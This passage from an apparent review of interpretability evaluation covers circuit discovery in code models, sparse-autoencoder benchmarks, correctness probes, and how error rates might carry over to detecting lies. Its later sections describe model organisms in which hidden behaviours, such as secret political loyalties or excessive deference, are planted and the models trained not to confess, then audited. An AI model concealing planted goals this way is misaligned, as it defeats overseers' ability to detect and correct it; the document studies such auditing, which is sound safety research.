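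In each of 20 tasks written for the study, the model chooses between two possible next tokens. One task tests whether the model tracks a variable's type. If the code begins with `current = set()`, a later use of `current` should be followed by `.add`. If it begins with `current = ""`, the later use should be followed by `+=`.

To find the circuit for a task, the researchers gave every neuron and channel an on-off switch. They fixed everything switched off at its average activation, and adjusted the switches to minimise

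task loss + λ × number of parts left on.

They looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which means assigning the right token a probability of about 86 per cent. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code equally well. Removing a circuit while keeping the rest of the model severely damaged performance.

The team studied three circuits by hand, for about a day each. The type circuit uses two attention heads. The first copies the name `current` to the position of `set()` or `""`. When the name appears again, the second head uses it to find that position and copies the value forward. The model in Wu and colleagues' assignment programs followed a chain in a similar way. These prompts don't distinguish the type from the token that set it, so the circuit could be tracking either. A program that gets its set from a function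 call would separate them.

Their best evidence comes from the circuit that decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. If this is right, a very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, while an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make it close too many. Both predictions held in the complete model, and the long-list failure also appeared in ordinary models of similar ability. A circuit that only fitted the task examples would be unlikely to predict new errors.

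Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not meet a stricter standard, which requires a circuit to keep working when any supposedly irrelevant part is replaced with its value from random text. In early tests, this standard was much harder to meet than one that uses average values instead. They chose averages partly because patching between matched prompts misses parts that carry the same information in both prompts, a problem that also affected the docstring study. For example, both prompts in a type-tracking pair use the same variable name, so patching would overlook the head that copies the name.

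The search also has a lot of freedom, since for each model and task the team ran 256 pruning jobs to tune the settings, then rescaled the circuit's output to fit the task better. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, replicated the main results and gave four lines of evidence that pruning can produce circuits that do not reflect the model's computation. Drori warns against judging methods only by the size of their circuits and how well those circuits do the task. This criticism concerns the pruning more than the sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested single weights instead, and could explain a substantial share of the nonzero ones in sparse models, a far larger share than in an ordinary model.

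Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to produce competitive models. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with linear maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a string with the other mark. A similar experiment on line endings had a weaker effect.

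### Searching for a preference for Python

Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, asked whether a small group of components makes code models write Python when nobody specifies a language. They studied the choice of language rather than a variable inside a program, and no reference circuit exists for that choice. The study therefore cannot show whether a search finds the right components, but it does show how much the result depends on the search method.

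They used five code models with 1.3 to 14 billion parameters, the instruction-tuned version of each, and three target languages: Rust, C# and PHP. Their main prompts contain a short example function, followed by a label such as `# language: python`, so that the next token should begin a function in that language. They measured

Δ = probability of target-language keywords − probability of Python keywords,

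and then subtracted Δ on the Python prompt from Δ on the matching target prompt to get the separation S. For CodeLlama and Rust, S is 0.82 − (−0.69) = 1.51.

S averaged about 1.6 on these prompts but never exceeded 0.012 on 128 pairs of naturally occurring functions. The natural prompts end wherever the code ends, and a keyword like `def` or `fn` is rarely a sensible continuation there. If the listed keywords have a total probability of 0.01, Δ must lie between −0.01 and 0.01, however strongly the model favours one language. The low values of S therefore do not show that the preference is weak.

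The higher figure does not show a strong preference either, because it compares a prompt labelled Rust with one labelled Python. A model with no preference that always followed the label could score close to 2. S was 12 per cent higher on average in the instruction-tuned models, which would be expected if S measures how closely models follow labels. With ten plain requests and no label, Δ leaned towards Python in 12 of 15 combinations of base model and language, but it ranged only from −0.39 to 0.08.

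To find a circuit, the researchers followed these steps:

1. Replace each attention head or MLP in turn with its average activation, and keep the k components whose replacement lowers Δ most.
2. Copy the activations of these components from the target prompt into the Python prompt.
3. Add components one at a time, starting with the largest individual effect, until they reach 90 per cent of the effect of all k.
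4. Compare the result with 30 random sets of the same size, and correct for the number of tests.

The number k is the budget. Together, the four columns below make up the study's 55 settings.

| Result | Base models, k = 12 | Base models, k = 40 | Instruction-tuned, k = 12 | Natural code, k = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | 15 | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| Circuit beats random sets | 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
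| Significant effect in the wrong direction | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Patching makes Δ positive | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Steering makes target syntax the top choice | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

A researcher who used 12 components would conclude that the behaviour is almost never localised, but one who used 40 would find a circuit in six of 15 cases. Only CodeLlama with Rust passed at both budgets. Four of the six circuits at the larger budget are statistically detectable but explain little of the behaviour, because they changed Δ by less than 0.07 and the model would need a change of about 0.7 to 0.9 to prefer the target language.

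The other two had large effects. In DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B with C#, the circuit contained 39 of the 40 candidates. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with PHP, the circuit had only four components, which changed Δ by 1.25. The search with a budget of 12 missed these four, either because some of them ranked below twelfth when the researchers removed components one at a time or because the third step failed to combine them. A larger budget can therefore help even when the circuit is small.

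The random sets are also a weaker control than they seem, because they match a circuit in size but not necessarily in component type. CodeLlama-7B has 32 attention heads and one MLP in each layer, so a randomly chosen component is nearly always a head, whereas the circuits consisted mainly of MLPs. Random sets with the same number of MLPs would show whether the chosen MLPs matter more than others.

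Five circuits had a significant effect in the wrong direction, making the model more confident in Python. Kumar and colleagues trace these to failed searches. In CodeLlama, copying activations from late layers into the Python prompt did similar damage for all three languages. For Rust and PHP, the search with 40 candidates kept a single MLP in layer 9, but for C# it found no smaller set and returned all 40, including the damaging ones. Returning every candidate does not always mean that the effect is spurious, since the largest positive effect in the study, 1.27 for Rust in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, also came from a full set.

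Steering used the average difference between activations on the two prompts, as does *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026). Steering changed the most likely next token to target syntax in 9 of 45 settings, but only three of those nine were at the ordinary strength. Four needed at least four times that strength, at which the generated text tends to become repetitive. In one model, strong steering towards C# produced more than 120 pieces of C# syntax on unrelated control prompts but never made C# syntax the most likely next token in the test. Steering with random directions of the same size would show how many of the nine successes depend on the chosen direction.

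### When two models seem to share a circuit

Researchers also compare circuits between models, and the result can depend even on how they break ties. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They generated the proofs from fixed logical rules and varied the names and distracting premises, so they knew which rules each proof needed, but not which model components should apply them.

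They compared an ordinary model with one in which 75 per cent of the weights were zero. For each, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in the circuit, then calculated

overlap = heads on both lists / heads on either list.

The average overlap was 0.67, which means about eight heads in common. But many heads had equal scores, and the program listed tied heads in numerical order. If every head in both models had the same score, this rule would pick the same ten heads for both and give a perfect overlap of 1. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, without changing the circuits or scores, the overlap fell to 0.03, or about half a head in common on average.

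Groups of connections had an overlap of 0.16, about the same as the random baseline. Comparisons between two circuits from the same model also need such a baseline. These circuits had an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80, but random circuits of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77.

Low overlap does not show that the models use different algorithms. Swapping two heads within a layer, along with their weights, leaves the model's output unchanged, so a head's number is arbitrary. Two models could run the same algorithm in different heads, and Sheng and Fu's examples show information following a similar path through different components.

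The researchers got more informative results from an intervention on proofs that combine two rules, such as proving "p and q" and then using it to prove "(p and q) or r". They took the sparse model after reinforcement learning and removed the components that appeared in the circuit for a combined proof but not in the circuits for its separate rules. Accuracy on the combined proofs fell from at least 97.5 per cent to between 29.5 and 94 per cent, depending on the task, while accuracy on the separate rules stayed at 99.5 per cent or more. The wide range suggests that these components are essential for some combinations and almost unnecessary for others.

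A single circuit can also merge two mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, searched for one circuit on an even mix of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. A faithfulness of 1 means a circuit matches the full Llama 3.1 8B model, and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit.

| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
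|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Most of the mixed circuit's connections came from the separate circuits, even though it looks like one good explanation of both tasks. Rai and colleagues found signs of the same problem within single tasks. They compared 136 pairs of variants, such as the same question with different wording, and each variant's circuit remained faithful on the other in only 43 pairs. Their tasks did not involve programming, but the assignment model that used a shortcut for answers on line 1 shows that code can produce the same situation. A search that averages over all line positions in that model could return one circuit for two procedures.

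### Predicting bugs from a model's internal graph

In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used circuits to judge whether generated code is correct. They had Gemma 2 2B write solutions to short programming problems in Python, Java and C++. For each line, they built an attribution graph, which represents the model's computation as a network of features. The features came from transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input. A classifier then predicted whether the line was correct from summary properties of the graph, such as its size, its density and how much of the computation the features left unexplained.

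The AUROC was 0.80 for Python, 0.68 for Java and 0.72 for C++. The best alternatives, based on the model's confidence or its hidden states, scored 0.51, 0.58 and 0.59. Classifiers trained on one language and tested on another scored only 0.53 to 0.62, which is weak support for the paper's claim that errors have universal structural signs.

The labels create a larger problem. They came from another language model, GPT-4o, and not from running the code. GPT-4o also had instructions to mark every line after the first violation of the task's requirements as wrong. Suppose that one five-line program is correct and another goes wrong on line 3:

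| Line | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | right | right | right | right | right |
| Faulty program | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |

A classifier that uses only the line number, and treats later lines as more likely to be wrong, has an AUROC of 0.79. It correctly ranks 16.5 of the 21 pairs of wrong and right lines, counting ties as half. The graphs could reveal the line number, because the count of active features tends to grow with the amount of text the model has processed. He and colleagues report that AUROC rose to nearly 0.92 for 30-line programs, which they attribute to richer internal signals, but longer programs also have more lines after the first error. Comparing the graphs with a classifier that uses only line number and program length would separate these explanations.

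He et al. also intervened on one program, a binary search in which the model had written `high = mid` instead of `high = mid - 1`. Setting a single feature to zero made the model write the correct line. They interpret the feature as a "greedy matching" heuristic and the repair as evidence that this heuristic caused the bug. The repair shows that the feature can affect this line, but random vectors also repaired many of the incorrect type predictions in Lucchetti and Guha's experiments. To support their interpretation, He et al. would have to suppress random features of similar strength in the same program, and suppress the chosen feature in other programs with the same bug.

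## Whether results on programs carry over to domains without labels

People mostly want interpretability methods for questions that no parser or interpreter can settle, such as whether a model is being honest, what it intends, or whether it knows a fact that it gets wrong. Suppose a probe for variable types has a false positive rate of 5 per cent, and a researcher builds a probe that flags lies in the same way. The 5 per cent applies to the lie probe only if the two cases are alike in everything that affects the error rate.

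Honesty also needs a different kind of label. Anyone can check whether a statement is false, but no outside tool can determine whether the model that made it was lying or mistaken. Campos and colleagues faced a similar ambiguity when they searched for the activations that control a model's verdict on code. They trained the search only on programs that the model had judged correctly, so the verdict always matched the test results. A probe trained only on statements that a model gets right has the same problem, because its labels can't separate what is true from what the model takes to be true.

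### What has to be similar

To apply an error rate from programs to honesty, a researcher has to assume four similarities:

1. **Representation.** The model encodes honesty in a form the method can read, as it does the program fact. A linear probe that works for types may fail for a property spread over a whole conversation.
2. **Surface cues.** Misleading cues are about as common in both domains, and the controls remove them equally well. Replacing variable names leaves a program's behaviour unchanged, but rewording a lie may turn it into a different statement.
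3. **Size and training.** The network that supplied the error rate resembles the one under study.
4. **Analyst choices.** The researcher picks the layer, threshold and prompts in the same way. With programs, people can tune these choices against the labels. Without labels they cannot, so the method will probably do worse than its published score.

### Why failure seems to carry over better than success

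A common argument is that failure on an easy case counts against a method in every domain, even though success there is little evidence that the method will work on harder cases. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, call their artificial benchmark for sparse autoencoders a "lower-bound test" for this reason.

The argument holds only if the labelled case is easier in every way that matters to the method. Programs are easy to label but not always easy for a model to represent. A model may clearly encode that Paris is not in Italy but never compute the running sum in `total`, so a probe that fails on running sums could still work on familiar facts.

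A testbed can also have a defect that makes a method fail. The very small gradients in InterpBench may have done this to attribution patching. *Pando* gives a more detailed example. It fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to follow small hidden programs, producing 720 models. Each program is a decision tree that answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy a car, using one to four of ten listed attributes. A language model then saw ten of a fine-tuned model's decisions and one interpretability method's output for the same ten inputs, and had to predict 90 more decisions.

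When the fine-tuned models gave no explanation or a misleading one, gradient-based attribution raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens (which converts a middle layer's activations into token scores as if that layer were the last) gave no reliable benefit. *Pando*'s analysis suggests that these methods mostly showed which attribute the model was reading and its value, not whether the hidden rule used that attribute. *Pando* treats the failures as informative about real audits, which should be harder.

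Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the fine-tuning had damaged the models. The models kept 85.7 per cent of the original model's conversational quality but only 46.7 per cent of the naturalness of its written reasoning. The team retrained 80 of them on the same rules with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most, and changes in model quality accounted for about 25 per cent of the variation in its improvement. Some of the logit lens's original failure may therefore have come from the damage, though this does not show that it works well on undamaged models.

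A positive control can help detect such defects. If a method finds something already well established in a network, its failure to find something else there is less likely to be due to a general fault in the network.

### Training a circuit finder on known circuits

Researchers can train a method on labelled networks and then apply it to networks without labels. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* does this with a graph neural network, which scores each connection in a transformer using activations, gradients and information from neighbouring connections. It is trained on networks with known circuits and then scores networks it has not seen.

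The researchers started with 84 InterpBench networks and added 8 that they built from TracrBench programs. To keep near-copies from appearing in both training and test data, they grouped networks that shared, for example, a program template or a circuit. They dropped 48 InterpBench networks because their circuits duplicated those of 8 others. They used 25 networks in 7 groups for training and 16 unrelated networks for testing.

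On the test networks, the median AUROC for connections was 0.946. It fell to 0.926 when neighbouring connections could not exchange information. These scores look excellent, but true connections are rare, making up 5.7 per cent of the total in the median test network. Suppose a network has 262 connections, of which 15 are true, and a method ranks 8 false ones above all 15. The AUROC is still

1 − (8 × 15) / (15 × 247) = 0.97,

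although a circuit made of the top 15 connections would contain only 7 true ones. The researchers therefore also limited each method to circuits no larger than the true one. The table gives medians over the 16 test networks.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Trained circuit finder | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| The same without exchange between connections | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| ACDC | 0.71 | 0.56 |
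| EAP | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| EAP-IG | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The trained finder transferred to unseen programs, including some in networks larger than any in its training data. But it found fewer than half of the true connections in the median network, and older methods that require no training on other networks did better. The ranking also depends on the measure. When the researchers calculated AUROC from every score threshold instead of ten fixed circuit sizes, ACDC had the highest median AUROC, 0.979.

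The study includes no test on a pretrained language model. All its networks come from compiled programs and lack the normalisation layers that ordinary transformers have, so the training networks differ much less from the test networks than from a real model. For real models, the researchers suggest judging circuits by faithfulness, but this measure can favour the wrong circuit.

### Correctness signals in new languages and benchmarks

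Campos and colleagues measured how much accuracy a predictor loses when only the data change. Two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then judged them with a single yes or no. The researchers tried to predict whether each verdict was right, using these signals among others:

- the probability the model gave to its own verdict
- a linear probe on the full activation
- a linear probe on six dimensions that DAS had found to control the verdict

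They changed either the programming language or the benchmark between training and testing. For the language change, they trained on programs in one of Python, C++ and Java and tested on programs in another, with problems of the same kind. For the benchmark change, they trained on LiveCodeBench, which has algorithmic puzzles, and tested on BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks that call software libraries, or the reverse. The table shows the AUROC for Qwen3-Coder.

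| Predictor | Same language | New language | LiveCodeBench only | Trained on LiveCodeBench, tested on BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.672 | 0.552 |
| Probe, full activation | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.699 | 0.480 |
| Probe, six dimensions | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.740 | 0.485 |

The two probes were equally good on familiar languages, but the six-dimensional probe did better on new languages. It beat the best predictor that did not use DAS by an average of 0.042 (95 per cent interval ±0.021). Random sets of six dimensions did much worse, so the advantage did not come from using fewer dimensions. But on BigCodeBench, both probes fell to about chance. For gpt-oss, neither predictor based on DAS was significantly better than the best alternative on new languages.

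Passing an interchange test did not guarantee a useful predictor. In layers 17 to 21 of gpt-oss, swapping the six dimensions changed the verdict as intended in 91 to 95 per cent of cases, but a probe on them scored only 0.52 to 0.58 on new languages. At layers 11 and 13, where swaps worked in 54 to 64 per cent of cases, the probe scored 0.56 to 0.68. A researcher without correctness labels might well choose the layer where swaps worked best and get a nearly useless predictor.

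Predictors of whether the program itself passes its tests transferred better. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe trained on LiveCodeBench scored 0.656 on BigCodeBench, compared with 0.688 for one trained there. But much of this transfer came from recognising hard problems. Among programs written for the same problem, every predictor scored only 0.58 to 0.64 when the language changed. A probe on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, scored 0.891 on familiar languages, slightly higher than a probe on the model's later judgement of the finished program, which scored 0.886. Good transfer is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the intended variable, since a surface cue can transfer too.

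### Artificial activations with known features

SAEs allow a different comparison, because researchers can train the same designs on artificial activations and on real ones. SynthSAEBench builds its activations from known feature directions, as Korznikov and colleagues did, but on a larger scale, with 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions. To resemble language, it makes some features far more common than others, makes some tend to occur together, and allows some only when a more general feature is present, as "golden retriever" requires "dog".

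Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs on this data and found several patterns already known from language models. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested parts of the dictionary to each reconstruct the activation, recovered the features best but reconstructed activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time, did the reverse. Two leading designs, JumpReLU and BatchTopK, performed almost equally. Ordinary probes trained on the labels also beat every SAE at detecting features, with an average F-score of 0.97 compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE.

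The researchers conclude that results on the benchmark transfer to language models. The evidence supports this for large differences between designs. But these patterns were known in advance, and a stronger test would be to predict the ranking of a new design before anyone tried it on a language model. They acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features or how strongly features are correlated in a real model.

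Their benchmark may also be harder than real activations in one respect. They estimate that its features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. If real models of that size have fewer features, the benchmark has more overlap than they do. Matching Pursuit recovers features less well as overlap increases, so part of its failure on the benchmark might not carry over to real activations.

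### Checking the scores themselves

To compare rankings on artificial and real activations, researchers need a trustworthy score for SAEs on real models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested the usual scores on 35 SAEs trained on the SynthSAEBench data. The true quality of an SAE was the average cosine similarity between its features and their best-matching known directions, with each direction used only once. The table shows how well three scores ranked the SAEs by this measure, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

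| Score | What it measures | Features used | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Whether a few features predict a concept | 16 | +0.82 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing features harms only the intended probe | 10 | −0.03 |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing features corrects a biased probe | 10 | +0.65 |
| Spurious correlation removal | Same | 500 | −0.64 |

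The sparse-probing figure is for concepts that combine several features, some of which are too rare to expect the SAE to learn them. Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the known directions, but spurious correlation removal ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, even with 10 features.

The scores that failed on artificial data also behaved badly on a real model. As Chanin trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, both removal scores computed with 500 features fell, which would mean that training made the SAEs worse. This is good evidence that the artificial test detected real faults in these scores. The exact correlations on artificial data are less stable. For spurious correlation removal with 10 features, the correlation ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the data.

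Rankings from artificial benchmarks cannot yet be checked against real-model scores when the SAEs differ only slightly. Chanin trained four similar versions of one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, three times each, and only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the versions. Four of those seven measured only reconstruction. If an artificial benchmark and a real-model score ranked the four versions differently, nobody could tell which ranking was wrong. Artificial activations also come without text, so they cannot be used to test scores based on written descriptions of features. This kind of score is one of those on which partly random SAEs nearly matched ordinary ones.

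### Models with planted behaviours

Models with planted behaviours are closer than programs to cases such as honesty and intentions. Researchers train a language model to have a hidden behaviour, then test whether someone else can find it. They call these models "model organisms", after the animals biologists study in place of humans. The researchers know which behaviour they planted but, as with a program fact, not how the model represents it.

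In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as secret political loyalties or excessive deference to users, across 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained some versions on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour, and then trained all of them not to confess. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about the planted behaviour. The table shows how often at least one guess was right when the investigator used different tools.

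| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply someone else began, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not use the model's internals. Tools that do helped mainly on models trained on documents. Among models whose training against confession used only examples of good replies, five such tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on those trained on documents, but success stayed at about 34 per cent on those trained on conversations. How useful a tool appears can therefore depend on how the researchers planted the behaviour.

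The investigator also limited the results. Some tools produced good evidence in separate tests but did not help the investigator, because it used them too little, could not pick out the useful output, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. An error rate measured with one analyst may therefore not apply to another. The success rates are also weak evidence about false positives, since all 56 models had a hidden behaviour and the investigator could make nine wrong guesses out of ten without penalty.

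For honesty, it also matters whether the interpretability method or ordinary questioning found the answer. In *Pando*, when models described their hidden rules truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any internal method. The paper proves that a tool's output can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

√(I / 2),

where I is the information the output adds about the model's decision, in nats, beyond the decisions and explanations already available. A gain of 5 percentage points therefore requires at least 0.005 nats of new information. A method tested on models that readily explain themselves may add nothing, yet appear to work.

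### Whether planted behaviours are too easy to find

The main objection to these tests is that training on one narrow topic leaves unusually clear traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) subtracted the original model's activations on unrelated text from the fine-tuned model's. In 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the difference revealed the topic of the fine-tuning. The paper concludes that these traces are artificially strong compared with those left by ordinary training on varied data, and recommends mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the fine-tuning data.

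Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training recipe matters. They planted three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models using seven recipes. They adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often, since a stronger behaviour would be easier to find. Their most realistic recipe altered part of the model's original DPO data, so that the model learned the behaviour along with everything else. They also trained more models on the first models' outputs.

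Behaviours were often harder to find in models trained with the realistic recipe, and generally much harder to find in models trained on another model's outputs. Otherwise, no recipe was consistently easiest across behaviours, interpretability methods and model families. A method's detection rate on a single recipe therefore poorly predicts how well it will find behaviour that arose by accident.

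Planted behaviours can also be too hard to find. When Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of these models, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). The 19 models share only three behaviours, so they are not independent cases, but the result agrees with the one for *Pando*. Narrow training can leave traces that help one method and cause damage that hinders another, so lowering every score would not correct for the artificiality.

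### Carrying an error rate across

None of the studies above provides an error rate for honesty or intentions. A researcher who needs one can still work out a range, using program facts as the starting point:

1. **Fix the method first.** Choose the layer, position, threshold and prompts by a rule that needs no labels from the new domain, and use the same rule on programs.
2. **Count unrelated cases.** Measure the detection rate and the false positive rate on programs, treating near-copies as one case. If a method makes no false report on n unrelated networks, the 95 per cent upper limit for the share of networks on which it would make one is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is 3.5 per cent for 84 networks but 17 per cent for 16, so duplicates can make a method look much safer than it is.
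3. **Change the data.** Repeat the measurement on new languages, benchmarks and models without retuning, and keep the worst result as well as the average.
4. **Run controls in the new domain.** Untrained networks, shuffled labels and reworded prompts need no knowledge of which answers are honest. If the method reports honesty where there is none to find, use that higher false positive rate.
5. **Plant known cases in the new domain.** Use several training recipes and include models with nothing planted. Wang and colleagues offer a way to vary the strength of a planted behaviour by mixing the weights of the original and trained models, W = (1 − q)W_original + qW_trained. Lowering q shows how quickly detection falls as the behaviour weakens.
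6. **Convert the rates into a probability.** If d is the detection rate, f the false positive rate and π the share of cases in which the property is really present, then

share of reports that are true = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Here are invented figures for a method that flags lies:

| Source of the rates | d | f | True reports if 10% of answers are lies | True reports if 1% are lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
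| Original programs | 80% | 5% | 64% | 14% |
| Worst result after a change | 50% | 20% | 22% | 2% |

Even with the better rates, most reports of lies are false when lies are rare. Nobody knows the base rate of lies, π, so the researcher should give results for several values.

The procedure assumes that the model represents honesty, that the planted cases resemble natural ones, and that moving to the new domain hurts performance no more than the worst change tested. The last assumption is the hardest to defend. If Campos and colleagues had tested only new programming languages, they might have expected their probe on the full activation to keep an AUROC of about 0.67, but it scored 0.48 on a new benchmark that was still in Python.
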